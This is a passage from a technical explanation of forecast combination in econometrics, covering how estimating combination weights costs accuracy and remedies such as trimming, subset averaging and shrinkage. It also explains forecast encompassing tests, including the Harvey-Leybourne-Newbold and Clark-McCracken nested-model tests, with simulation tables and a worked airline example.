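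They simulated the possible gains by drawing error correlations at random, subject to two conditions suggested by the survey: the forecasters are equally accurate, and their own errors are not negatively correlated. They also required the optimal weights to be nonnegative. With seven forecasts and 100 past errors, estimating the weights adds at least 6% to the error, and nearly all of the simulated gains over the simple average were smaller than that. With 200 past errors, it adds 3%, and about 90% of the gains were still smaller.

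The next table gives MSEs for seven forecasts and weights estimated from 100 errors. The unforeseeable shock and each forecaster's own error both have a variance of 1. A redundant forecast's error here equals the average error of the useful forecasts plus unrelated noise.

| Forecasts | Optimal weights, known | Optimal weights, estimated | Simple average | Best past subset | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
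| Two useful, five redundant | 1.500 | 1.596 | 1.715 | 1.528 | 1.689 |
| Six useful, one redundant | 1.167 | 1.242 | 1.183 | 1.232 | 1.181 |
| Random, optimal weights nonnegative | 1.404 | 1.495 | 1.427 | 1.464 | 1.426 |
| Random, optimal weights unrestricted | 1.313 | 1.398 | 1.469 | 1.465 | 1.464 |

In the third row, the optimal weights would beat the simple average by 1.6%, but estimating them causes a 6.5% loss. In the last row, where the optimal weights can be negative, they would gain 10.6%, so the estimated weights do comfortably better than the simple average. The argument that gains are small therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the optimal weights are not negative. The survey data support this assumption much less directly than they support the assumptions of similar accuracy and positive correlation.

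Changes in the optimal weights over time can also favour the simple average, mainly when a break makes the old weights misleading or when the forecaster responds by using a shorter window, which increases estimation error. A regression on past errors estimates the average past weight, which may be wrong for the next forecast, but a simple average also uses fixed weights and misses the changes. Drift around a stable average raises the MSE of both by the same amount.

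Finally, the simple average sometimes scores better only by chance. Chan and Pauwels (2015), in *Is it optimal to combine forecast with a simple average?*, simulated a series and compared the average of forecasts from two poor models with a forecast from the true model. Over five test periods, the average had the lower MSE more than 40% of the time, but a standard test of equal accuracy found a significant difference in fewer than 4% of the cases.

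A small gain from combining is hard to detect even over a long test period. In the worked case with ρ = 0.95 and k = 1.02, suppose the forecaster knows the optimal weight and scores the combined forecast on 40 new errors. If the errors are normal and independent over time, the measured saving has a standard error of about 3.1% of model 1's MSE, more than three times the true saving of 0.9%. It would take about 1,700 errors for the true saving to reach two standard errors.

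*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that, to a first approximation, estimating the weights adds no variability to the usual comparison of forecasts. Variability in the underlying models can then be much larger than the differences due to the weights. This is compatible with the estimation-error explanation. Because the MSE is flat around the optimal weight, the increase in MSE from estimating the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/T, while sampling noise in a measured MSE shrinks only with the square root of the number of test errors. In long samples the noise is therefore much larger than the increase, but in a record of 20 or 40 errors the increase is still large enough to matter.

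### What the remedies are worth for two models

The usual remedies all restrict the weight, and whether this helps depends on the true optimal weight. The next table compares them for three pairs of models with 40 past errors, assuming normal errors that are unrelated over time. Each figure is the approximate expected change in MSE relative to keeping model 1.

| Method | ρ = 0.95, k = 1.02 | ρ = 0.95, k = 1.10 | ρ = 0.50, k = 1.40 |
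|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weight, if known | −0.9% | −1.7% | −5.8% |
| Optimal weight, estimated | +1.5% | +0.8% | −3.4% |
| Estimated weight kept between 0 and 1 | +0.3% | +0.7% | −3.6% |
| Correlation ignored | −0.6% | +6.5% | −1.9% |
| Simple average | −0.5% | +7.5% | +9.0% |
| Ideal shrinkage towards equal weights | −0.6% | +0.3% | −3.7% |

The simple average is a good choice for the first pair, whose models are almost equally accurate, but a bad one for the other two. For the second pair, none of the practical methods beats model 1. For the third pair, which has a low error correlation and a large difference in accuracy, even 40 errors are enough to make estimating the weights worthwhile.

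### Ignoring correlations

A forecaster who ignores the correlations between errors weights each forecast in proportion to the inverse of its MSE. For two models, the weight on model 2 is 1/(1 + k²), where k is the ratio of model 2's RMSE to model 1's. Smith and Wallis recommend these weights over the full formula, which includes the correlations. In Clemen and Winkler's comparison, these weights did about as well as the simple average.

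Weighting forecasts by the inverse of their MSEs works because the estimated weight varies little from sample to sample. For two equally accurate models with ρ = 0.95 and 40 errors, its standard error is about 0.025, compared with 0.49 for the estimated optimal weight. Common shocks affect both MSEs in the same way and largely cancel out of their ratio.

Inverse-MSE weights avoid extreme values, but they are always positive, so they can't be used to identify a redundant model. In the second pair above, the optimal weight on model 2 is −0.38, but inverse-MSE weighting gives it 0.45.

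### Trimming negative weights

Radchenko and colleagues show that setting negative weights to zero, known as trimming, makes the weight less variable but adds some bias. In one of their simulations, with 30 observations and a true optimal weight of −0.29, trimming at zero removed almost all of the variance but left a bias of 0.29. A lower limit of −0.26 did better, cutting the variance from 0.0125 to 0.0049 with little bias. The best limit depends on the unknown optimal weight, so the forecaster has to estimate it from data.

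Requiring nonnegative weights also has the same effect as reducing some entries of the estimated covariance matrix and then applying the unrestricted formula, as Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025) explain in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*. For the second pair, with M1 = 1, M2 = 1.21 and C = 1.045, setting the weight on model 2 to zero is equivalent to lowering C to 1.00 and M2 to 1.12 before applying that formula. This correction is sensible if sampling error made the estimate of C too high.

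Radchenko and colleagues tested several versions on one- and two-year-ahead forecasts from the euro-area SPF. The table shows each version's MSE divided by the MSE of equal weights, so figures below 1 are improvements.

| Weights | Inflation, 1 year | GDP, 1 year | Unemployment, 1 year | Inflation, 2 years | GDP, 2 years | Unemployment, 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 8.96 | 0.87 | 1.07 | 3.81 | 5.34 | 4.63 |
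| Negative weights set to zero afterwards | 1.02 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Nonnegative weights required during fitting | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Some negative weight allowed, limit chosen from past data | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

The method in the last row limits the sum of the absolute weights. Most of the benefit comes from preventing extreme weights. Imposing the limit during fitting usually works better than trimming the weights afterwards, because the remaining weights can adjust. With the limit in place, allowing some negative weight adds little, except in forecasts of unemployment.

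These improvements are large, but the test covers only 16 quarters starting in 2014. Year-ahead forecasts overlap, so those quarters contain only about four separate years of outcomes. Timmermann, Genre and colleagues (2013) found a different pattern in the same survey. Few of their combinations beat equal weights for GDP growth or unemployment, but the evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation. A forecaster should not count on gains of 20% or more from trimming.

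### Averaging a chosen subset

Another option is to drop some forecasts and average the rest. Elliott and Liao propose this because, under their restrictions, it is optimal in the cases where averaging all the forecasts does worst. Their method computes the past MSE of each possible subset's average and picks the subset with the lowest MSE. It doesn't require inverting a matrix, and it can still choose the average of all the forecasts.

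In simulations, subset averaging came close to the known optimal weights when five of the seven forecasts were redundant, with an MSE of 1.528 against 1.715 for the simple average. With only one redundant forecast, the search for a subset added more error than it removed, and the MSE was 1.232 against 1.183 for the simple average. Subset averaging is therefore most useful for a large pool that contains several near-copies, which a forecaster can often identify from the models' inputs without a search.

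With two models, the only subsets are model 1, model 2 and the pair. The choice between model 1 and the average then depends on whether the optimal weight on model 2 is above one quarter. This is much easier to determine than the exact weight, but it can still be hard. At ρ = 0.95 and with 40 errors, the estimated weight has a standard error of about 0.5, which is twice the distance between one quarter and one half.

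### Shrinking towards equal weights

Shrinkage moves the estimated weight part of the way towards one half. If the forecaster keeps a fraction q of the distance between the estimate and one half, the expected MSE is lowest at

q = (w − 1/2)² / [(w − 1/2)² + variance of the estimated w]

For the pair with ρ = 0.95 and k = 1.02, this gives q = 0.14 with 40 past errors. The resulting forecast beats the simple average by less than 0.1% of model 1's MSE. For the pair with k = 1.10, q is 0.79 because the true weight is far from one half. The formula uses the true weight, which a real forecaster has to estimate, so a real forecaster will do somewhat worse than the figures in the table.

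Clemen and Winkler shrank the whole covariance matrix towards one in which all the models are equally accurate and equally correlated. For nominal GNP one quarter ahead, the MSE fell steadily as they shrank more, from 21.6 when the prior counted as four observations to 18.4 when it counted as 100. Three quarters ahead, less shrinkage did better. The MSE was 38.7 with the four-observation prior and 43.1 with the 100-observation prior, compared with 43.8 for the simple average.

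*When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* uses the later part of its divided test period to choose how much to mix the estimated combination with the simple average. This is the two-forecast problem again, with the two combinations in place of the two models. The mixing step estimates only one number, however many forecasts there are, so the loss from estimating it is about 1/T instead of (m − 1)/T.

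The application uses 13 predictors and data from 1996 to 2019 to forecast the US equity premium. One month ahead, the mixture had a lower MSE than the historical mean for every sample split, by up to 5.4%, including some where both of its components did worse than the mean. The chosen mixture was close to equal weights at this horizon and moved towards the estimated weights at longer ones. At 12 and 24 months, other versions of optimal weights did best. Adding data up to the end of 2024 reduced the gains, so 5.4% probably overstates the gain to expect in future.

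Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, shrink towards weights based on past accuracy rather than equal weights, and give less weight to forecasts far from the current consensus. Their method beat its benchmarks on Walmart sales and in the SPF, including when forecasters joined and left. It is less useful with only two models. Both forecasts are always equally far from their average, so if that average is the consensus, the current forecasts only pull the weights towards one half.

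## Testing whether one forecast encompasses the other

With a few dozen past forecast errors, the estimated weight on model 2 is often less than two standard errors from zero. So before choosing a weight, a forecaster can test whether there is good evidence that model 2 adds anything to model 1.

The test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the forecaster keeps unless the data are hard to reconcile with it. Here the null is that model 1 encompasses model 2, so that the optimal weight on model 2 is zero. The numerator of that weight is M1 − C, the average of e1² minus the average of e1·e2, so the null is the same as

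E[e1(e1 − e2)] = 0

where E stands for the average over an indefinitely long record. Under the null, then, the gap between the forecasts, e1 − e2, has no linear relationship with model 1's error. If the average is positive, model 2 deserves a positive weight.

Swapping the models gives the null that model 2 encompasses model 1, E[e2(e2 − e1)] = 0. The products e1(e1 − e2) and e2(e2 − e1) sum to (e1 − e2)², so their expectations sum to the expected squared difference between the forecasts. Both nulls can therefore hold only if the forecasts are identical.

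### The regressions and what their nulls mean

Forecasters test for encompassing with several regressions, which restrict the weights in different ways.

| Regression | Null | Meaning of the null |
|---|---|---|
| e1 on e1 − e2 (weights sum to one) | Slope is zero | No weighted average beats model 1 |
| Outcome on both forecasts (free weights) | Weight on model 2 is zero | Model 2 adds nothing to the best multiple of model 1's forecast |
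| Outcome on both forecasts and a constant | Weight on model 2 is zero | Model 2 adds nothing to the best straight-line adjustment of model 1's forecast |
| e1 on model 2's forecast | Slope is zero | Model 2's forecast does not help to predict model 1's error |

The last row is Chong and Hendry's original test, which fixes model 1's weight at one. Forecasters often add a constant to this regression and to the sum-to-one regression to allow for bias. For free weights, Dimitriadis and Schnaitmann (2020), in *Forecast Encompassing Tests for the Expected Shortfall*, use a stricter definition that requires model 1's weight to be one and model 2's to be zero. Rejecting this stricter null may show only that model 1's forecast needs rescaling.

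One of these nulls can hold while another fails. In the shop example, sales equal 100 + A + B plus a shock, model 1 should forecast 100 + A + B, and model 2 should forecast 100 + A. The table gives the true coefficient on model 2 after each of two mistakes. The last two regressions include a constant.

| Mistake | Weights sum to one | Free weights | e1 on model 2's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models add 0.5A instead of A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
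| Model 1 adds 1.25(A + B) instead of A + B | 0.31 | 0 | −0.25 |

In the first row, the earlier case that a weighted average cannot correct, model 1 responds too strongly to both inputs. Multiplying its forecast by 0.8 and adding 20 lowers its MSE from 10.25 to 9, and including model 2 then gives no further improvement. A weighted average can dampen model 1 only by including model 2, which lowers the MSE to 9.55. The sum-to-one regression therefore gives model 2 weight for reducing an error that rescaling model 1 alone would reduce further.

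Clements and Harvey (2006), in *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts*, found the same pattern in simulations. When each forecast used its own inputs efficiently, the sum-to-one, free-weight and Chong-Hendry nulls were either all true or all false. When the forecasts used their inputs inefficiently and also left out a relevant variable, the free-weight null could be true while the other two were false. They prefer the free-weight test with a constant, partly for this reason and partly because noise in the models' fitted coefficients does not distort it in large samples. With twice as many forecasts as observations for fitting the models, a sum-to-one test at the 5% level rejected a true null about 14% of the time.

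The sum-to-one regression has an advantage when the series drifts. Clements explains that the forecast error and the gap between the forecasts are then usually stable, even though the outcome and the forecasts are not, so the usual critical values still apply. This regression also matches the decision to take a weighted average. It is sensible to use it for that decision and to run the free regression to check whether model 1 mainly needs rescaling.

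A teaching example from The Economics Network, with 112 quarters of artificial data and two forecasts with MSEs of 0.17 and 8.81, shows why the check is useful. In the free regression with a constant, the worse forecast gets a weight of 0.01 with a t-statistic of 0.9. There is no sign that it adds anything, so the better forecast appears to encompass it. But the better forecast's weight is 0.85 with a standard error of 0.03, which is more than four standard errors below one, so scaling down its movements would probably improve it.

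### The test step by step

The standard test for weights that sum to one comes from *Tests for Forecast Encompassing* (Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold, 1998). It requires only the two columns of held-out errors. Let T be the number of forecasts and h the number of periods ahead.

1. For each date, compute d = e1(e1 − e2).
2. Take the mean of d. This is M1 − C, the numerator of the optimal weight.
3. Compute the variance of d, dividing by T. If h is above 1, also compute the covariances of d with its own values 1, 2, … up to h − 1 periods earlier, again dividing by T, and add twice their sum to the variance. Call the result V.
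4. Compute the statistic

   √(T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T) × (mean of d) / √V

5. Compare it with the upper tail of a t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom, and reject the null if the statistic exceeds the critical value.

The covariances in step 3 allow for the shocks that overlapping forecasts share. The square root in step 4 replaces √T and corrects a small-sample bias in V. With 20 forecasts made four periods ahead, this correction lowers the statistic by about 18%. For forecasts one period ahead, the procedure is the ordinary t-test of whether d has a mean of zero.

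The test is one-sided on the assumption that nobody would use a negative weight. A large negative statistic suggests that the optimal weight on model 2 is below zero, in which case the best convex combination is model 1 alone.

If either model is biased, the forecaster can subtract each model's average error from its errors before step 1. The same steps work for forecasts of an event's probability. Clements and Harvey point out that the usual quadratic score for such forecasts is just the squared difference between the probability and an outcome coded as 0 or 1.

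### Why the ordinary t-test is unreliable

The regression of e1 on the gap gives a t-statistic, but its ordinary standard error is right only if the size of model 1's error is unrelated to the size of the gap. This holds under the null when the errors are jointly normal, because uncorrelated jointly normal variables are independent. Real forecast errors often have heavier tails, and a turbulent quarter tends to produce both a large error and a large disagreement between the models. A few such quarters can determine the slope. The ordinary standard error does not allow for this, so a separate test is useful.

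If the two models' errors follow a joint t distribution with ν degrees of freedom (the lower ν is, the heavier the tails), the variance of the ordinary t-statistic in long records is (ν − 2)/(ν − 4) times what the test assumes.

| Error distribution | Actual variance ÷ assumed variance | Share of true nulls rejected by a 5% one-sided test |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 5% |
| t, 10 degrees of freedom | 1.33 | 8% |
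| t, 6 degrees of freedom | 2 | 12% |
| t, 5 degrees of freedom | 3 | 17% |

Collecting more errors does not help, because these are large-sample figures. Harvey and colleagues reported this lack of robustness in 1998 and proposed alternatives. The test above avoids the problem by estimating the variance of d directly, which includes any relationship between large errors and large gaps. According to Harvey's 1997 doctoral thesis, *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, the recommended test also tolerates errors that are correlated between models or over time, and volatility that changes over time. With changing volatility, though, step 3 may need more covariances than the horizon implies.

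### Long horizons and short records

For forecasts more than one period ahead, V can be negative, which leaves the statistic undefined. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, measured how often this happens. For forecasts six periods ahead, V was negative in about 20% of simulated samples of 16 forecasts and over 40% of samples of eight. In simulations based on a published study of euro-area inflation, with quarterly data and 21 to 29 forecasts, V was negative rarely for forecasts one year ahead, in about 15% of samples for two years ahead, and in a third for three years ahead.

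Treating a negative V as zero makes the test reject far too often. Treating it as a failure to reject is safer but reduces power, the chance of rejecting a false null. For multi-period forecasts, Harvey and colleagues recommend a method that Coroneo and Iacone proposed in 2016. It estimates the variance by averaging the strength of the m slowest cycles in d, and this estimate can't be negative. Usually m is the cube root of T, rounded down, and the test uses a t distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. With 40 errors, m is 3, and the 5% critical value rises from 1.68 to 1.94. For forecasts one period ahead, the standard test has accurate rejection rates even in very short records and is more powerful than this alternative.

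### The airline forecasts in both directions

The 1953 airline forecasts look one month ahead, so h is 1. The next table gives d for each null.

| Month | e1 − e2 | Box-Jenkins encompasses: e1(e1 − e2) | Smoothing encompasses: e2(e2 − e1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | −4 | 12 | 4 |
| February | −16 | 160 | 96 |
| March | 6 | 144 | −108 |
| April | 4 | 88 | −72 |
| May | −12 | 108 | 36 |
| June | −5 | 110 | −85 |
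| July | 34 | 340 | 816 |
| August | 18 | 36 | 288 |
| September | 1 | −11 | 12 |
| October | −1 | 10 | −9 |
| November | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| December | 6 | −42 | 78 |
| **Mean** | | **79.6** | **88.0** |
| **√V** | | **100.4** | **241.0** |
| **Statistic** | | **2.63** | **1.21** |

For Box-Jenkins, the statistic is √11 × 79.6/100.4 = 2.63. This exceeds 1.80, the 5% critical value with 11 degrees of freedom, so the test rejects the null that Box-Jenkins encompasses exponential smoothing. For the reverse null, the statistic is 1.21, so it is not rejected. Taken literally, these results mean that exponential smoothing might make Box-Jenkins redundant, but not the other way round. However, the optimal weights are nearly equal, at 0.47 on exponential smoothing and 0.53 on Box-Jenkins, so the evidence that each model adds something is about equally strong on average.

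The results differ because of July, when exponential smoothing had its largest error and the forecasts were furthest apart. July accounts for 76% of the variance in the right-hand column, but also for 77% of the total, so leaving it out does not produce a rejection. That column's statistic falls to 0.66, while the one for Box-Jenkins rises slightly to 2.71. If a single month accounted for the whole total and d were zero in every other month, the statistic would be exactly 1, however large that month's value was, so one month's success for a model can never produce a rejection by itself.

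The ordinary regression t-test gives the opposite result. Its statistic is 1.67 for the null that Box-Jenkins encompasses exponential smoothing and 1.84 for the null that exponential smoothing encompasses Box-Jenkins, so it narrowly rejects only the second. The ordinary standard error is too large in the first test because Box-Jenkins made its largest errors in March, April and June, when the two forecasts were close together. It is too small in the second because exponential smoothing made its largest error when the forecasts were furthest apart.

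Serial correlation weakens the result further. The month-to-month correlation of 0.54 in the combined errors suggests that the forecasts are inefficient. The correlation in d is lower, at 0.19 for the Box-Jenkins null and 0.10 for the reverse. For forecasts that may be inefficient, Clements and Harvey suggest including a minimum number of covariances that depends on the length of the record. For twelve forecasts, the minimum is two. Including two, and setting h to 3 in the small-sample factor to match, lowers the statistics to 1.85 and 1.03. The Box-Jenkins null is still rejected, but narrowly. Removing each model's average error, without these covariances, gives 2.74 and 1.38, so bias does not explain the difference between the two directions.

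### The four possible outcomes

Testing in both directions can end in four ways.

| Null: model 1 encompasses model 2 | Null: model 2 encompasses model 1 | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Test does not reject | Test rejects | Keep model 1, unless the standard error leaves room for a useful weight on model 2 |
| Test rejects | Test rejects | Combine |
| Test rejects | Test does not reject | Look for influential periods before replacing model 1 |
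| Test does not reject | Test does not reject | Treat the record as too short to decide |

Dimitriadis and Schnaitmann note that researchers commonly treat rejections of encompassing in both directions as a reason to combine the forecasts. Each model then contributes useful information that the other lacks. The rejections do not determine which weights to use, and a simple average may still beat estimated weights.

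Model 1 is by definition the model with the lower MSE in the record, so when the test rejects only the null that model 1 encompasses model 2, this usually means that one direction of the test was noisier than the other. Combining the forecasts is then more reasonable than switching to model 2. If model 2 encompassed model 1, model 1's MSE would be higher than model 2's by the average squared gap between the forecasts. In the airline data, the Box-Jenkins MSE would have been about 168 higher, but it was 8 lower.

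Both nulls can be true only if the forecasts are identical. If the test rejects neither null for two different forecasts, it has failed to reject a false one, so the result doesn't show that the forecasts are interchangeable. This often happens when the two models are very similar, because the record then contains little information about the weight. The choice between such forecasts can depend on cost or convenience, since no convex combination of them could gain much.

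Some researchers have turned these rules into automatic procedures. Kisinbay (2007), in *The Use of Encompassing Tests for Forecast Combinations*, drops a forecast from the pool when another one encompasses it. On US macroeconomic data, these combinations had a lower MSE than benchmark models in most cases, although beating a benchmark model is often easier than beating the simple average. Costantini, Gunter and Kunst, in *Forecast Combinations in a DSGE-VAR Lab*, compared test-based weights with equal weights and Bates-Granger weights on data simulated from a macroeconomic model. Bates-Granger weights generally did better than equal weights, while the benefit of test-based weights depended on the sample size and the forecast horizon.

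### Why equal accuracy is a different question

Forecasters often compare two models with a test that Diebold and Mariano proposed in 1995. Its null hypothesis is that the models are equally accurate. For squared errors, the procedure is the same as above except that d is e1² − e2².

The Diebold-Mariano test, under squared-error loss, uses the difference e1² − e2², which equals the difference between the two encompassing products, e1(e1 − e2) and e2(e2 − e1). If the models are equally accurate, these products have the same average and the optimal weight on model 2 is one half. The Diebold-Mariano test therefore checks whether this weight is one half, while the encompassing test checks whether it is zero. Two equally accurate models are the best candidates for combining, provided their errors are not perfectly correlated.

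In the airline data, the equal-accuracy statistic is −0.15, so the test does not come close to rejecting equal accuracy. A forecaster who ran only this test might conclude that either model will do and miss the 20% reduction in MSE that the simple average gives.

The opposite mistake is to drop a model because it is significantly less accurate. With an error correlation of 0.5 and an error ratio of 1.4, the weaker model has almost twice the MSE of the better one, a difference that would be clear in a long enough record. Yet giving the weaker model its optimal weight of 0.19 would produce a combined forecast with an MSE 5.8% lower than the better model's.

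### What the test can miss

At the break-even point described earlier, the true weight equals the standard error of its estimate. A 5% one-sided test rejects when the estimate is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero, so the estimate must be more than 0.645 standard errors above the true weight. If the estimate is normally distributed, the test rejects about 26% of the time.

| True weight, in standard errors | Chance that a 5% test rejects |
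|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 26% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 2.5 | 80% |
| 3 | 91% |

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of forecast errors, so an 80% chance of rejection requires about six times as many errors as breaking even does. For the pair with an error correlation of 0.95 and an error ratio of 1.02, that means about 650 errors, or more than 160 years of quarterly forecasts. The next table shows the approximate power with 40 normal, serially independent errors.

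| ρ | k | Optimal w | Share of MSE saved at optimal w | Chance that a 5% test rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.30 | 0.9% | 15% |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.5% | 26% |
| 0.50 | 1.40 | 0.19 | 5.8% | 43% |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 25% | 88% |

The test reliably detects a gain from combining only when the gain is large. For the two equally accurate models with an error correlation of 0.95, the simple average would achieve the full 2.5% gain without estimating weights, but the test fails to detect that gain about three times in four. A failure to reject is therefore weak evidence that combining gains nothing, especially for models built on the same data.

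Applied studies sometimes misinterpret encompassing tests. *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026) tests whether a new method for forecasting recessions encompasses standard benchmarks. In most cases the coefficient on the benchmark is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which the study calls "strong and consistent statistical evidence" that the new method is superior. But such a coefficient may also be statistically indistinguishable from a value that would make combining worthwhile. In a few cases the benchmark's coefficient is significant, yet the study still concludes that the new forecasts dominate because their coefficient is much larger. A significant coefficient on the benchmark is evidence against encompassing, regardless of the size of the other coefficient.

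Reporting the estimated weight with a confidence interval makes it harder to overlook how uncertain the estimate is. In the airline data, the ordinary regression gives a 95% interval of about −0.15 to 1.10 for the weight on exponential smoothing. That range includes 0 (Box-Jenkins alone), 0.5 (the simple average) and 1 (exponential smoothing alone).

A rejection can also mislead, because the test tends to reject when the estimated weight is unusually high. Suppose the true weight is one standard error above zero. In samples where the test rejects, the average estimate is about 2.25 times the true weight, and the expected loss from estimation error is about 1.8 times the gain from using the optimal weight. A forecaster who used the estimated weight in those samples would do worse on average than with model 1 alone. After a rejection, it is therefore safer to shrink the weight towards one half,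 or to average the forecasts if their MSEs are close, than to use the estimate unchanged.

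## Where the standard test misleads

The standard encompassing test takes no account of how the forecaster fitted the models. That omission matters most when one model contains the other.

### When one model contains the other

The usual way to test whether unemployment helps to predict inflation is to fit a small model that uses only past inflation, with errors eS, and a large model that adds past unemployment, with errors eL. The null hypothesis is that the small model encompasses the large one, which here means that the true coefficients on past unemployment are zero.

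If the null is true, the two models differ only by estimation noise. As the fitting sample grows, the estimated extra coefficients shrink towards zero and the forecasts converge, so the product d = eS(eS − eL) approaches zero in every period. The mean of d and its standard error then both approach zero, and their ratio need not follow a normal distribution.

Clark and McCracken (1999), in *Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy and Encompassing for Nested Models*, derived the correct distribution for forecasts one period ahead, with both models refitted by least squares as each observation arrives. This distribution depends on the number of extra coefficients and on P/R, the number of forecasts divided by the number of observations in the first fit. With one extra coefficient and P/R = 1, the 5% critical value is 1.33, rather than the normal distribution's 1.645. A forecaster who uses the normal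 value will reject too rarely and discard some useful inputs.

They also proposed a statistic that does not divide by the vanishing variance:

ENC-NEW = P × (mean of d) / (MSE of the large model)

It needs its own critical values. These are for the 5% level:

| Extra coefficients | P/R = 0.1 | P/R = 0.4 | P/R = 1 | P/R = 2 | P/R = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 1.08 | 1.58 | 2.09 | 2.69 |
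| 2 | 0.77 | 1.48 | 2.23 | 2.89 | 3.63 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 2.18 | 3.01 | 3.89 | 4.96 |

If the large model has one extra coefficient, the first fit uses 100 observations, and there are 40 forecasts, the test rejects when the mean of d exceeds 2.7% of the large model's MSE.

In one simulation, the outcome depends on its own previous value and, when the null is false, on 0.2 times the previous value of another variable. The first fit uses 100 observations, and all tests use the 10% level. The power figures use critical values adjusted so that every test rejects a true null exactly 10% of the time.

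| Forecasts | True nulls rejected: t-test, normal critical values | True nulls rejected: ENC-NEW | Power: t-test | Power: ENC-NEW | Power: F-test on all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.0% | 11.8% | 27% | 49% | 75% |
| 20 | 9.0% | 11.0% | 39% | 60% | 78% |
| 40 | 7.6% | 10.3% | 58% | 73% | 84% |
| 100 | 6.5% | 10.5% | 85% | 91% | 94% |
| 200 | 5.7% | 10.0% | 98% | 98% | 99% |

ENC-NEW has a large advantage in short records. *Comparing forecast accuracy* (2013), a later simulation study, also found it the most powerful of the tests compared, though it can reject a true null slightly too often.

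The last column shows the ordinary F-test of the extra coefficient, computed on the whole sample. It has the most power because it uses the most data, so a held-out test wastes data if the aim is to find out whether an input belongs in a model. But specification searches distort the F-test more than a held-out test. With 20 forecasts, when Clark and McCracken chose the number of lags of each variable separately to get the best fit, the F-test rejected a true null 20% of the time and ENC-NEW 14%.

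ENC-NEW can still fail badly if the small model has too few lags. In a second simulation, the outcome depended on its last two values, but the Schwarz criterion, a common method for choosing the number of lags, chose only one in 67% of samples. The other variable was correlated with the missing lag, so it appeared useful. ENC-NEW rejected a true null 34% of the time with 40 forecasts and 47% with 100. Adding another lag or two of the outcome to both models and rerunning the test is a useful check before concluding that a new input helps.

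The Diebold-Mariano test of equal accuracy is a poor substitute for the encompassing test. When the large model's extra inputs are useless, noise in their estimated coefficients raises that model's expected MSE, so the test is less likely to reject in its favour. With 100 forecasts and normal critical values, the test rejected a true null only 2% of the time. A common correction reduces the large model's MSE by the average squared difference between the two forecasts. This turns the accuracy test into the encompassing test, because eS² − eL² + (eS − eL)² equals 2eS(eS − eL), where eS and eL are the small and large models' forecast errors.

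A correct rejection does not mean the large model forecasts better. If the coefficient in the first simulation is 0.1 instead of 0.2, leaving the input out raises the MSE by about 1.3%, while estimating its coefficient from 100 observations raises it by about 1%. The best weight on the large model is then only about 0.57, by the earlier formula for combining nested forecasts.

Clark and McCracken found something similar in US data. They forecast the quarterly change in core inflation from 1987 to 1998, with and without past changes in unemployment as predictors. The MSEs were 0.420 for the small model and 0.412 for the large one, a difference far from significant. But ENC-NEW was 5.19, well above its 10% critical value of 1.02. These figures imply an optimal weight of about 0.54 on the large model and an MSE of about 0.395 for the simple average, 4% below the large model's.

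### Nested forecasts several periods ahead

For longer horizons there is generally no table of critical values to look up. Clark and McCracken (2001), in *Evaluating Direct Multi-Step Forecasts*, show that the distributions then depend on features of the data, such as the serial correlation that overlapping forecasts create. They recommend simulating the critical values with a bootstrap:

1. Fit the small model one period ahead to all the data, fit a separate equation for the extra input, and keep the residuals. Correct the coefficients for small-sample bias.
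2. Draw residuals at random, with replacement, and use them to build artificial series in which the extra input has no effect on the outcome.
3. Fit both forecasting models to the artificial series exactly as to the real one, and compute the test statistic.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times. The 95th percentile of the statistics is the 5% critical value.

If volatility changes over time, one option in step 2 is to keep the residuals in their original order and multiply each by a random draw from a standard normal distribution.

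The bootstrap matters most at long horizons. In a simulation based on inflation and factory capacity use, with 100 observations and 40 forecasts, the encompassing t-test was run at a nominal 10% level with large-sample critical values. It rejected a true null 12% of the time one quarter ahead and 30% of the time twelve quarters ahead. It rejected too often mainly because the variance of d is hard to estimate. The bootstrap reproduces this imprecision in its artificial samples, and in a comparable setting four quarters ahead it reduced false rejections to about 11%.

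ENC-NEW is still more powerful than the t-test. One simulation modelled GDP growth and the gap between long and short interest rates. With bootstrap critical values for both tests, ENC-NEW detected in 70% of samples that the gap helps forecast growth four quarters ahead, compared with 48% for the t-test.

Normal critical values are adequate only at short horizons and when P/R is below about 0.1. Clark and McCracken point out that five years of forecasts would then need 50 years of earlier data.

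### Pitarakis's split-sample test

Pitarakis (2023), in *Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test*, avoids both the special tables and the bootstrap. The mean of d is the average of eS² minus the average of eS·eL. He replaces the second average with one computed in two pieces. If there are n forecasts and the split comes after the first m, the numerator of his statistic is

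average of eS² − ½ × (average of eS·eL over the first m + average of eS·eL over the rest)

This is the usual mean of d when m is at the midpoint. If m is elsewhere, the expected value under the null is still zero in large samples, but the variance no longer vanishes. Dividing by an estimated standard error then gives a normally distributed statistic at any horizon.

In simulations with 250 to 1,000 observations, horizons from one to 24 periods, and a split after 45% of the forecasts, the test rejected a true null between 8.9% and 12.3% of the time at a nominal 10% level. Its power depends heavily on where the forecasts are split. With about 375 one-period-ahead forecasts and a weak input that soon returns to its average, power was 19% with a split at 30% and 41% with a split at 45%.

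The convenience probably reduces power. The input in that experiment lowers the MSE by about 1%. In a roughly comparable simulation by Clark and McCracken, where the input lowers it by about 1.3%, ENC-NEW had 61% power with only 200 forecasts.

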